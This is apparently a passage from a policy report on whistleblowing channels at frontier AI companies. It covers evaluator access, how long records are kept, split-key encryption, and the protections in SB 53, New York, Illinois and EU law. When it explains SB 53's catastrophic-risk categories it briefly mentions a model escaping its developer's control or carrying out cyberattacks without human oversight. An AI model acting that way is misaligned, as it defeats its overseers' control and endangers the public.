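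An ombudsperson is a neutral official outside the normal chain of command whom staff can consult in confidence. Under the profession's usual standards for companies and universities, an ombudsperson does not conduct formal investigations or make binding decisions. An ombudsperson could help the employee choose where to take her report, or warn the board that several people have raised the same worry, but could not establish whether the vice president hid the result. An ombudsperson's confidentiality is also less secure than a lawyer's, since a US federal appeals court refused to recognise a privilege for ombudspersons in *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas* (1997). None of the companies in the Future of Life Institute's survey listed an ombudsperson among the people who could receive reports.

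An outside law firm can investigate properly because it has trained interviewers and can review thousands of documents quickly. But the company is usually the client, so it holds the attorney-client privilege and can keep the findings secret. The firm may also hope for more work from the company. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days, the law firm WilmerHale examined the events. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary saying that his conduct had not required his removal, but it did not publish the full report, so outsiders could not judge the reasoning. A firm would be more independent if a committee of outside directors hired it and agreed in advance on what to publish.

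A board committee that receives reports directly would help most when a test result has been suppressed, because no executive could stop the report from reaching it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has the power to delay a release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that staff could report to a board member or committee, but the examples of where to report in its January 2026 policy include neither. AIWI suggested letting staff who disagree with an outcome go directly to the Safety and Security Committee.

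Directors work part-time and have few staff of their own, so they can't read every complaint about a biased output and would often have to ask Compliance to investigate. The committee could limit its work by receiving only reports that accuse a senior executive or that Compliance has closed over the reporter's objection. Directors also have duties to the company, so they are not neutral, though they are usually less invested in a particular release than the executive who ordered it.

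Several companies could instead pay for a standing panel of experts to review disputed reports from all of them. If five companies contributed equally and one left in anger, the panel would lose a fifth of its income, whereas a reviewer with a single client would lose all of theirs. The panel would also see more cases than any one company's reviewers and could learn from them. No AI companies are known to have set up such a panel, and none of those in the institute's survey reported a standing agreement with independent outside experts to help investigate reports.

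Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and suggests that independent bodies could start doing so under voluntary arrangements. Staff reports would be harder to share than safety arguments, because they may contain accusations against named people and a competitor's secrets. Panel members would also be hard to find, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for a company that builds them and may still own its shares. Anthropic's test for outside reviewers would exclude anyone with a stake in the company under review.

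### Whether staff can report to embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in expanding outside evaluators' access, KJZZ reported. He promised them "employee-like access". Evaluators who work inside a company and talk to its researchers every day might seem obvious people to tell about a concern. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommended that such evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have clear ways to escalate what they find.

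OpenAI's terms for its assessors fall well short of a confidential reporting channel because they do not extend to every employee with a concern. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, according to OpenAI, their access could include discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work under assessment.

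Apollo's terms are the clearest. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI selects the employees the team may speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who was not selected and wants to report the suppressed test result would therefore risk revealing herself to OpenAI by asking to talk.

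An employee on the list could speak to Apollo, but she would not be much safer. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. To ask for confirmation, Apollo would presumably have to tell OpenAI what it had heard, which could help OpenAI guess the source.

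The confirmation rule can silence Apollo, but it also stops a rumour from appearing in a report as a finding. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. An employee's tip could also lead Apollo to a log that it is allowed to read, and Apollo could then publish the finding without relying on the employee's word. None of this requires OpenAI to know who approached Apollo.

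Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to speak to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In the letter by Korbak and colleagues, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Apollo's terms do give staff a clear but restrictive rule.

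Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to a reporting channel. Anthropic tells its staff to share information with METR, so an employee could mention the missing test result in an ordinary conversation, and METR could look into it. But Anthropic has not publicly named METR as a recipient of reports about breaches of its policy, so the protections for those reports may not cover the conversation.

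METR might also be able to file a report itself. According to AIWI, the version of Anthropic's reporting policy published in December 2025 appeared to let research partners and evaluation organisations use the channel. An evaluator could then report the missing result without naming the employee who mentioned it, although Anthropic's investigators would probably ask how the evaluator found out.

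## How long identifying records are kept, and when they are deleted

Until someone deletes the reporter's name and identifying details, a hacker, a careless administrator or a court order can expose her, even if the company has closed the case and everyone who reviewed her report behaved well. But if the company dismisses her a year later, the same files may be her best evidence that her managers knew what she had reported.

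### The records that one report creates

Suppose the employee who saw the cyberattack test gives a hotline vendor her name and asks the vendor not to share it with her employer. The table lists the records her report creates and how long each is useful.

| Record | What it is for | When it stops being useful |
|---|---|---|
| Name and proof of employment | Confirming that she works there; supporting a retaliation claim | When she can no longer sue |
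| Contact details or passcode | Asking her questions; telling her the outcome; checking for retaliation | After the last check |
| Message thread | Investigating; showing what the company learned and when | When she can no longer sue |
| Attachments | Testing whether the allegation is true | When investigators have compared them with the company's own copies |
| Technical logs of her visit | Detecting attacks on the reporting site | Within days or weeks |
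| Log of who opened the case | Catching snoopers; showing which managers knew | When she can no longer sue |
| Case notes | Justifying the decision to auditors or a court | After the audit, or when any claim has expired |
| Outcome | Noticing that the same problem has come up before | Perhaps never |
| Backups and the vendor's copies | Recovering from a failure | When the company deletes the original |

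A single retention period for the whole file would be too long for the technical logs and too short for the record of the outcome. Attachments are the hardest to set a period for. A test log that a reporter attaches may carry her username in its metadata, and her copy adds little once investigators have pulled the same log from the company's system. But if someone has altered the company's version, hers may be the only accurate copy left, so investigators need to compare the two before anyone deletes hers.

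The risk of a leak depends about as much on how many copies of a record exist as on how long they are kept. Suppose each copy of a reporting employee's name has a 2% chance of leaking in any year (an invented figure). One copy has a 6% chance of leaking over three years and an 18% chance over ten. If the vendor, the company and a backup provider each hold a copy for three years, and leaks are independent, the chance that at least one leaks is 17%. Deleting two of those copies at the start would lower the risk to 6%, nearly the same reduction as keeping a single copy for three years instead of ten.

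Old reports also become easier to trace, because later language models will probably be better at identifying a text's author than the ones Desai and colleagues tested.

### What European law requires

Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, an organisation may keep personal data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose it is held for requires. The regulation gives no number of years, so a company has to decide why it is keeping each record before it can work out when to delete it. It must also tell the people concerned how long it will keep their data or, if it can't, how it will decide.

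The European Union's *Provisions applicable to internal and external reporting*, a chapter of its 2019 Whistleblower Directive, add rules specific to reports. Organisations must keep a record of every report they receive, so a company can't protect a reporter by deleting her report on arrival. They may store each record only as long as necessary and proportionate to comply with the Directive or other laws. If they collect personal data that is clearly irrelevant to the case, they must delete it without undue delay. For example, if the employee mentions that a colleague missed the release meeting because he was ill, the company should delete the mention of his illness straight away, without waiting for the case to close.

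The Directive also allows organisations to document reports made by telephone. If the line records calls and the caller consents, the organisation may keep either a recording or a full transcript. If the line does not record, staff may write minutes. The organisation must offer the caller the chance to check, correct and sign the transcript or minutes. This lets her correct any technical point the operator misunderstood, but her signature is another identifying record, so a caller who wants to leave as few of these as possible may prefer the web form. Once she has agreed a transcript, the vendor has little reason to keep the recording.

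The French data protection regulator, CNIL, gives more detailed guidance in *Délibération no 2023-064 du 6 juillet 2023* (2023), a standard for companies and vendors that handle whistleblowers' reports. The standard isn't binding, but a company that departs from it has to justify and document its reasons. A report stays in the active files until the company makes its final decision, which it must do within a reasonable time. The report then moves to a restricted archive, where the company may keep only what it needs to protect people from retaliation, to bring or defend legal claims, or to audit its procedures.

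If the company starts disciplinary or court proceedings against the accused, or against someone who abused the channel, it may keep the data until the proceedings end or the time for appeals runs out. It may also keep archived data as evidence for a lawsuit that has not yet begun. It may keep truly anonymised data indefinitely.

CNIL's *Les durées de conservation des données à caractère personnel* (2026), a table of retention periods for staff records published in April, appears stricter than the 2023 standard. It lets a company keep data from a report after the final decision only if the company documents this and nobody is identifiable. Read literally, this would force a company to delete the reporter's name on the day it closed the case. But the table probably condenses the 2023 standard, because both rest on the same French law, and the standard quotes a passage from that law allowing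 storage for as long as needed to protect the reporter. A cautious company would remove identifying details from closed cases by default and record its reason whenever it kept a name.

Germany's 2023 Whistleblower Protection Act, Italy's Legislative Decree 24 of 2023 and Spain's Law 2 of 2023 set specific retention periods for records of reports.

| Country | Normal limit | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
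| France | No fixed number of years; as long as handling the report and protecting the people in it require | Anonymised data have no limit |
| Germany | Three years after the procedure closes | Longer if the act or another law requires it and it is proportionate |
| Italy | As long as necessary, and at most five years after the reporter learns the final outcome | None comparable in the same rule |
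| Spain | Three months after receipt if no investigation has begun; ten years at most in any case | Evidence that the reporting system works, with ignored reports in anonymised form only |

Germany's rule is the easiest to check because it sets a deletion date. Italy's five years are a maximum, so a company that routinely kept every file for the full period without needing it would also break the rule. Spain's three-month limit has the awkward side effect that a company that ignores a report for three months then has to delete it. The exception for records that show the system works helps an auditor more than it helps the person whose report was ignored.

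Companies must normally delete data without delay once its retention period ends, but Datenschutz Hamburg's *Digitaler Frühjahrsputz* (2025), a notice from the city's data protection regulator, accepts that deletion can take some weeks in a complex system.

### What US law requires

No general federal law makes an American company delete a whistleblower's report. California's Consumer Privacy Act, which has fully covered employees' data since 2023, comes closest. It forbids larger businesses to keep personal information longer than reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed, and requires them to tell staff how long they will keep it or how they will decide. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco and earn far more than the act's revenue threshold. But the act sets no fixed period, and its exceptions for legal duties and legal claims give a company broad grounds to keep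 a file.

American law is much more specific about when a company may not delete records. A company must preserve anything relevant to a lawsuit as soon as it reasonably expects one, which can be well before anyone sues. Its lawyers issue a legal hold, an instruction to staff and vendors that overrides the normal deletion schedule until the dispute is over.

In the best-known case on the subject, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, equities saleswoman Laura Zubulake sued the bank UBS for sex discrimination and for retaliating against her when she complained about it. In 2003, the judge held that the bank's duty to preserve evidence had begun about four months before she filed her charge with the federal authorities, because colleagues were already marking emails about her as legally privileged. Bank staff had deleted relevant emails even after lawyers told them not to. The judge later told the jury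 that it could assume the missing emails would have hurt the bank's case, and in 2005 the jury awarded Zubulake about $29 million.

Since 2015, the federal rules have allowed a judge to give that instruction for lost electronic records only if the company deleted them to keep them from the other side. If the company was careless and the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order lesser remedies, such as letting the employee present evidence about the deletion. Under a criminal statute that Congress passed after the Enron scandal, anyone who knowingly destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years, even if the investigation has not started.

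These penalties give American lawyers a good reason to recommend keeping files, and they have no comparable reason to recommend deleting them. A company can still delete old reports safely if it follows a written schedule that predates the dispute and stops deleting when a legal hold begins. The Zubulake decision let companies keep overwriting disaster-recovery tapes during a lawsuit, except for tapes known to contain key people's documents that were unavailable elsewhere.

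A legal hold can also require a company to keep the records of a reporter who has no part in the dispute. If any OpenAI staff reported concerns about the Hugging Face attack through the company's hotline, OpenAI would probably have to keep those reports until California's lawsuit over the attack ends. A company can keep a report without publishing it, and a court can allow the company to black out names, but the reporter can't know in advance whether the court will.

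Legal holds also bind employees, and OpenAI lists failing to keep records under one as an example of misconduct. If an employee received a hold notice about the cyberattack test and let her chat app erase messages about it, the company would have a legitimate reason to discipline her. A reporter who expects to sue has a duty to preserve evidence even if no one sends her a notice.

### What AI companies and intermediaries have stated

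OpenAI gives no retention period in the main text of its reporting policy or in the appendix for the European Union. In that appendix, OpenAI promises to handle personal data from European reports in line with the GDPR, which would require it to tell staff the retention period or the criteria for setting it. Perhaps it does so in a separate privacy notice for employees. For some kinds of concern, including retaliation and harassment, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether anyone has punished her, so it needs some way to reach her for at least that long.

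Anthropic's published policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy does not give a retention period either. The company may have set one in its separate policies on other misconduct, which AIWI found it had not published.

In its winter 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute gave all eight companies 0 out of 10 on its whistleblowing criterion for data retention and deletion policies. It may have given these scores only because it found no information, but then staff looking for a deletion date would not find one either. Meta scored 5 for its system of documenting cases, a criterion that includes "defined retention policies", so it may have unpublished retention rules.

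The institute's standard for a good policy is also questionable. It includes specified retention periods, "typically 5-7 years", secure deletion and collecting as little data as possible. A company that kept identifiable reports for seven years would exceed Italy's maximum by two years and Germany's normal limit by four. The range makes more sense for de-identified case files, which help a company notice when a third person complains about the same executive. A better standard would set one retention period for the reporter's name and another for the substance of the report.

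A hotline vendor doesn't normally have one retention period for all its clients, because each client decides how long to keep its own cases. CNIL expects vendors to commit in their contracts to respecting the client's limit. The client also has a right to get its data back when the contract ends. If the vendor has been withholding reporters' names, a company that changes vendors could receive those names with the rest of its data, which could do serious harm. The contract should therefore require the old vendor to destroy the names or pass them directly to the new vendor.

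GlobaLeaks, the free reporting software, lets the organisation that runs a site set an expiry date after which it automatically deletes a report. The 21-day limit at AIWI's Third Opinion suits a service that answers general questions and does not investigate. A company that deleted cases that quickly would often lose them during an investigation.

### When deletion helps the employer

As long as a reporter's name is on file, it can be disclosed, whether lawfully or by accident. The Whistleblower Directive lets national law require disclosure of a reporter's identity in an official investigation or court case if this is necessary and proportionate. The authorities must warn the reporter first, unless a warning would endanger the case. Germany's *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2023) lets a reporting office give the name to prosecutors who ask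 for it in criminal proceedings. It also does not protect the identity of people who report false information deliberately or through gross negligence.

The accused can also ask for the file. Under French guidance from CNIL, anyone whose personal data a company has processed in a case has a right to see that data, within limits that protect other people's rights. A clerk then has to black out everything that points to the reporter and may miss something, a risk that ends once the file is deleted.

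Deleting records early can hurt a reporter who later sues for retaliation, because she usually has to show that the people who punished her knew about the report. Suppose the employee with the cyberattack test reports in March, the company closes the case in June, and her vice president dismisses her in November, supposedly to cut costs. She needs the message thread, the case notes and, above all, the log showing that the vice president opened her file in May. If the company deleted these records in June, he can say he had never heard of her report, and she may be unable to prove otherwise.

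The company also chooses how long records are kept. A short retention period can help an employer that expects a lawsuit at least as much as it helps reporters.

Whether it is more dangerous for a reporter if her name is kept or deleted depends largely on whether anyone at the company has learned it. If nobody has, keeping the name can do her little good and a lot of harm, so the vendor should delete it early. Once a manager knows who she is, deleting the name no longer hides her identity from him, and it removes the proof that he knew. Companies could make it a rule to keep identifying records longer whenever someone outside the reporting team has learned or guessed the name. They would need to ask the investigators whether this has happened when they close a case, while people still remember.

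Companies tend to delete the log of who opened a case file sooner than the file itself. CNIL recommends keeping records of staff access to computer systems for six months to a year, and extracting the relevant entries if the company needs them as evidence for disciplinary or court proceedings. That limit is sensible for monitoring employees in general, but if a reporter is dismissed 14 months after her report, the proof of who read her case notes may have been deleted even though the notes remain. The company can prevent this by copying the access log into the case file when it closes the case.

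Reporters in Europe have the right to ask the company for a copy of their personal data. If they need the data for a legal claim, they can also ask the company to block it instead of deleting it, even if the company has no further use for it. To use either right, a reporter has to know the deletion date and act before it. An anonymous reporter would also have to prove that the file was hers, perhaps with her passcode, and might reveal herself by asking.

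### Ways to keep the evidence without exposing the reporter

A company can remove the reporter's name soon after the case closes and keep the substance of the report, which works well for spotting patterns. If a second employee says in 2030 that someone hid a test result, the company can see that it received a similar report in 2027.

Under CNIL's standard, a company may keep data indefinitely only if nobody in them is identifiable, and it must make sure this remains true. Replacing her name with a case number isn't enough, because anyone with the list linking numbers to names can reverse it. Even a report made without a name can identify the reporter under data protection law. If 25 people attended the release meeting, the company has to remove any mention of the meeting, and probably the model's code name and the month. The record may then be reduced to "an employee reported that a team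 left a test result out of a release file; investigators found this to be true". A board could use that to look for repeated failures, but it wouldn't prove what a vice president knew in May.

A dated receipt gives the reporter some of the proof to keep herself. CNIL requires companies to acknowledge every report so that the reporter can claim legal protection. The acknowledgement should state the time and summarise the information and attachments she sent, and the company may not require her to identify herself to get it. NASA's aviation reporting system similarly sends reporters back the date-stamped slip with their name on it.

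Such a receipt remains available even if the company later deletes its records. It proves that the company received a particular report on a particular day, so it rebuts any claim that the report never existed. The vice president may still not have read the report or known who wrote it. An anonymous reporter can show that she was the author by producing her receipt in court, but the employer can reply that it did not know this until then.

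A full summary is also dangerous to keep at home, because it contains company secrets and shows at a glance what she did. The vendor could instead issue a receipt with only the date, its digital signature and a hash of the report. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and it changes completely if even one letter is altered. She would still need an exact copy of the report to compare with the hash, and the safest place for that copy is her lawyer's office.

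Another remedy is to encrypt the name and divide the key among several people, using the same mathematics that Callisto uses to match reports. The vendor encodes the key in a line, gives one point on the line to the reporter's lawyer and another to an independent director, and keeps a third for itself. It then destroys its record of the line and the other two points. Any two of the three holders can recover the key by combining their points, called shares, but none of them can do it alone.

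If each of the three holders has a 5% chance of leaking a share, and they act independently, the chance that at least two leak is about 0.7%. Splitting the name also makes it less likely to be lost by accident. If each holder has a 10% chance of losing a share, the chance of losing at least two, and therefore the name, is about 3%, compared with 10% for a single holder. These figures understate the risks, because the holders aren't fully independent. One court order could cover both the vendor and the director, and a director who is loyal to the chief executive might ask the vendor for help. The holders would have to agree in advance on when they may combine their shares, for instance when the reporter asks in writing or when a court orders it.

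Split keys preserve evidence better than the other remedies because the name can be recovered without being readable in the file. They protect only the name, though, so the access log and case notes need to be kept the same way. Otherwise, the lawyer will recover a name that nobody disputes but still be unable to show who knew it.

Copies of deleted files remain in backups. If the vendor encrypts each case with a separate key, it can destroy that key to make every encrypted copy of the case unreadable at once, including copies on tapes it can't easily edit. The US standards agency NIST recognises this as a way of erasing data. The method fails if the key is also in a backup, and it doesn't affect copies that someone has already decrypted, such as a PDF in a manager's mailbox.

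The method is also risky because it works immediately. A company that overwrites its backups over 90 days has that long to notice that it deleted the wrong case, but once a key is destroyed, the case can't be recovered. Destroying a key during a legal hold has the same effect as shredding the documents. The vendor should therefore check for holds and ask a second person to confirm before it destroys anything, and it should warn the reporter some weeks ahead so that she can object.

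### A schedule for one report

Suppose the employee with the cyberattack test works in the Munich office of an American AI company, and German law covers her report. She files it through a web form on 1 March 2027 and gives the vendor her name. The company acknowledges the report by 8 March and closes the case on 1 June.

The table shows when each record would be deleted under a careful policy in two scenarios. In the first, nobody sues. In the second, the company dismisses her on 15 September 2027, and she challenges the dismissal in court on 4 October, within the three weeks German law allows. The last appeal ends on 30 April 2031. The three-year limit comes from German law, and the other dates are choices the company could defend.

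| Record | If nobody sues | If she sues |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address of her device | The vendor never records it | The vendor never records it |
| Irrelevant personal details in the report | 8 March 2027 | 8 March 2027 |
| Company network logs from the day she reported | 1 March 2028 | Relevant entries by 31 May 2031, the rest on 1 March 2028 |
| Her private contact details | 1 June 2028 | By 31 May 2031 |
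| Her name, the messages, attachments, case notes and access log | 1 June 2030 | By 31 May 2031 |
| Backups of those records | 30 August 2030 | By 29 August 2031 |
| De-identified summary | No end date | No end date |

The vendor never records her internet address because the same web form serves named and anonymous reporters, and CNIL strongly advises companies against collecting data that could re-identify anonymous ones. The contact details are kept for a year after the case closes because the Future of Life Institute asks companies to watch for retaliation for at least 12 months. None of the eight companies in its winter 2025 index scored any points for this. Backups last 90 days longer than the originals because the company overwrites them on a 90-day cycle. If the vendor destroyed the encryption key on 1 June 2030, the backups would become unreadable the same day.

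In the lawsuit version, the company has to stop the deletion schedule by 4 October 2027, and someone has to restart it in 2031. Restarting is easy to forget, because the lawyers who issued the hold may have left by then and nobody complains about a file left in an archive. A hold reviewed every six months would be harder to overlook.

Under this schedule, the company could also delete her file while she can still sue. Suppose it doesn't dismiss her but passes her over for promotion in autumn 2027, and she only later suspects why. German law normally gives people three years to claim damages, counted from the end of the year in which the claim arose and they knew, or should have known, the basis for it. She could therefore have at least until 31 December 2030 to sue, but a company following the three-year deletion rule would lawfully destroy her file, and the evidence in it, on 1 June 2030,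 seven months earlier. The German act would let the company keep the file longer if it had a good legal reason, and a claim that could still be brought is probably one.

If she worked in San Francisco, the company would have no fixed deletion date. It would have to preserve the file from the time it reasonably expected her to sue, possibly before it dismissed her. After the last appeal, California's privacy act would bar it from keeping her name longer than reasonably necessary, but the company would decide how long that was.

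## Which reports the law protects, and to whom they may be made

Good records help a dismissed employee only if the law protected her report. Whistleblower laws usually protect a report only if the worker who makes it, the concern it raises, and the person or body that receives it all fall within categories the law covers.

Most people who build frontier models work in California, where two overlapping statutes protect whistleblowers. The state's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to the government or inside the company. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, added protection for some AI staff who report a danger even when no law has been broken.

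### Which staff and which dangers SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Outsiders can't easily check how much computing a developer has used. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a January 2026 analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, listed OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer, though some of its rivals have probably passed both thresholds since.

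SB 53 gives its extra protection only to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. LawAI points out that a court could read this definition broadly enough to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly enough to include only part of the safety team. The employee who saw the cyberattack test almost certainly counts if running such tests is her job, but an engineer who only heard about the result may not.

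SB 53 doesn't protect contractors or outside evaluators. The legislature removed contractors while amending the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Excluding contractors leaves a serious gap, because AI companies often hire them to attack their models in search of weaknesses. A contractor who works full time for one company for years could argue in court that she is really an employee.

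A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if it comes from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
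- The model carries out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The cyberattack test could fall outside this definition for two reasons. First, Bullock and Arnold, who invented the case, put the damage at tens of millions of dollars, far below $1 billion, although an attack that cut off power to hospitals might injure more than 50 people. Second, the model attacks only after someone has coaxed it, so the company could argue that a human directed the attack. LawAI reads SB 53 as excluding any cyberattack that a human directs, however large. LawAI also worries that employees will stay silent because they can't calculate whether a new kind of risk passes the threshold. For example, SB 53 doesn't specify whether a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths is "material".

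The employee would do better to report a broken rule. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also follow their published safety frameworks and may not mislead the public about whether they do. The company in the hypothetical misdescribed its test results, but it might reply that a test pointing to tens of millions of dollars in damage had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A breach of the framework is therefore probably the stronger ground, if she can find one.

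Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects any employee who reports a broken rule, including those who aren't "covered employees" under SB 53. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and remains protected if that belief turns out to be wrong. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* welcomed much of SB 53 but argued that its narrow limits may discourage employees with reasonable concerns. Section 1102.5 makes those limits less harmful, provided that staff know about it.

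### SB 53's anonymous internal process

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to run a "reasonable internal process" that lets covered employees report anonymously. Employees need only believe in good faith that their information shows a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law's transparency rules. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken, which a hotline with a passcode would allow but a one-way mailbox would not. The law doesn't require an outside vendor or define "reasonable", and LawAI worries that a company could hand the process to its own lawyers or to an executive whom a report might accuse.

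At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them, the company need not share it with that person, but the accused person's allies among the other officers and directors may still read it. Sharing reports this way makes it harder for a compliance office to hide one, but it also lets more people who might recognise the author read it, and SB 53 doesn't require the company to remove identifying details first.

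SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. LawAI thinks companies will often be able to do so, especially if only covered employees can use the process. If 60 of a company's 5,000 staff were covered, opening the process to everyone would make the pool of possible reporters more than 80 times larger, though most of those people couldn't have known about the reported issue. AIWI praised OpenAI's policy for not limiting its anonymous channel to covered employees. It also found that the policy mentions neither the quarterly reports to officers and directors nor the notice of legal rights that developers must give covered employees, though OpenAI may still provide both.

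An employee needs only good faith to use the process properly, but as LawAI points out, SB 53 gives her no claim if she reports without reasonable cause and the company identifies and fires her. She can show reasonable cause by including more facts, but those facts also make her easier to identify.

### Reports to California's Attorney General

SB 53 protects a covered employee's report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. LawAI thinks "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. Compliance officers who read hotline reports may not count as covered employees either, because they aren't obviously responsible for the risk of safety incidents. A court would probably not let a company punish someone for using a reporting process that the same law requires, but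 the company could argue otherwise from the wording. Section 1102.5 avoids this problem because it protects reports of lawbreaking to any employee with authority to investigate.

SB 53 also bars developers from using a contract or policy to prevent these reports. An exit agreement like the one OpenAI used in 2024 could not lawfully stop a covered employee from reporting to the Attorney General. It is less clear whether the ban covers former employees, because SB 53 defines a covered employee as "an employee".

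The Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline that covered employees can use. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, whoever conducts the initial review of a call must keep the identities of the caller and her employer confidential. LawAI's criticism that California's external channels have no confidentiality rules is therefore not quite right. However, the duty covers only the initial review, so a caller may want to ask what happens to her name afterwards.

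SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, so the employer can't get a copy by filing a records request. But the Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Before doing so, the office must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, though the law doesn't list risks to the reporter. However, the yearly summary of reports that the Attorney General must produce from January 2027 may not compromise a covered employee's confidentiality.

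Even a protected report may not lead to any change. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

### What a Californian employee can win

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons if she had never reported.

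Suppose an employee makes a report and the company later dismisses her as one of 40 redundancies. An email shows that her vice president complained about the report and then added her name to the list. The company would need strong evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, such as a staff ranking it drew up before she reported.

She can also ask the court for a temporary order before the trial, such as one giving her back her job. The court has to consider whether refusing the order would scare her colleagues out of speaking up, and an order it grants stays in force during an appeal. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

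The Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, an amount that a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The maximum penalty for breaking SB 53's transparency rules is much higher, at $1 million.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff, Kodama and Chen (2026) describe it as similar to SB 53, but with more detailed safety frameworks and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents instead of California's 15 days. The main benefit for whistleblowers is that the additional requirements give them more potential violations to report. If a company has not reported a serious incident after a week, an employee in New York could report a breach of RAISE. A colleague in San Francisco could not report a breach of SB 53 until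 the 15 days had passed, unless the incident posed an imminent risk to life, in which case California's deadline is 24 hours.

New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of its Labor Law, already covers contractors, and it protects reports of dangers even when no law is broken. It sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough. However, an employee normally has to make a good-faith effort to notify her employer before she goes to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent danger. An anonymous hotline report might count as notice, but she would later have to prove that she sent it.

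Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. Any duty it places on developers gives staff another possible violation to report, but the state's general whistleblower statute already goes further than SB 53 on dangers. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, that statute protects any employee in the state who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. The employee with the cyberattack test would have a much easier case in Illinois than in California, because she wouldn't have to estimate the damage.

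### The EU Whistleblower Directive and the AI Office's tool

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects more people than SB 53. It covers former staff, contractors, job applicants and shareholders, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. SB 53 does not protect relatives, which LawAI considers a particular problem in the San Francisco area, where both spouses often work in AI.

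Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, and an outside party may run it. Whoever runs it must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Except in official investigations and court cases, only authorised staff may learn the reporter's identity without her explicit consent. She can also go to a public authority without reporting internally first.

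Member states apply the Directive through their own laws and can decide whether organisations must accept anonymous reports. But if an employer identifies and punishes someone who reported anonymously, she has the same protection as a person who gave her name.

The Directive originally covered breaches of a list of EU laws, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. Kodama and Chen gave August 2026 as the start of enforceable protection for employees whose contracts are under EU law. The reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach. That should be easier to show than a catastrophic risk under California law, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public. Releasing a model may be a breach if the company's staff think anyone could get around its safeguards.

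The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, goes a little further. Kodama and Chen quote its signatories' promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about large-scale risks on reasonable grounds. The promise applies even if no law has been broken. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed this part of the code, but Meta has not. An employee probably couldn't sue a company for breaking the promise, so its value depends on whether the European Commission enforces it.

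The Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. A reporter fills in a web form in any official EU language and can attach files. She can stay anonymous and log back in to read updates and answer questions, as with a company hotline. The form runs on a commercial vendor's software, so she has to trust that vendor with her metadata. The main difference from a hotline is that her report goes to a regulator, which can demand documents from the company and fine it.

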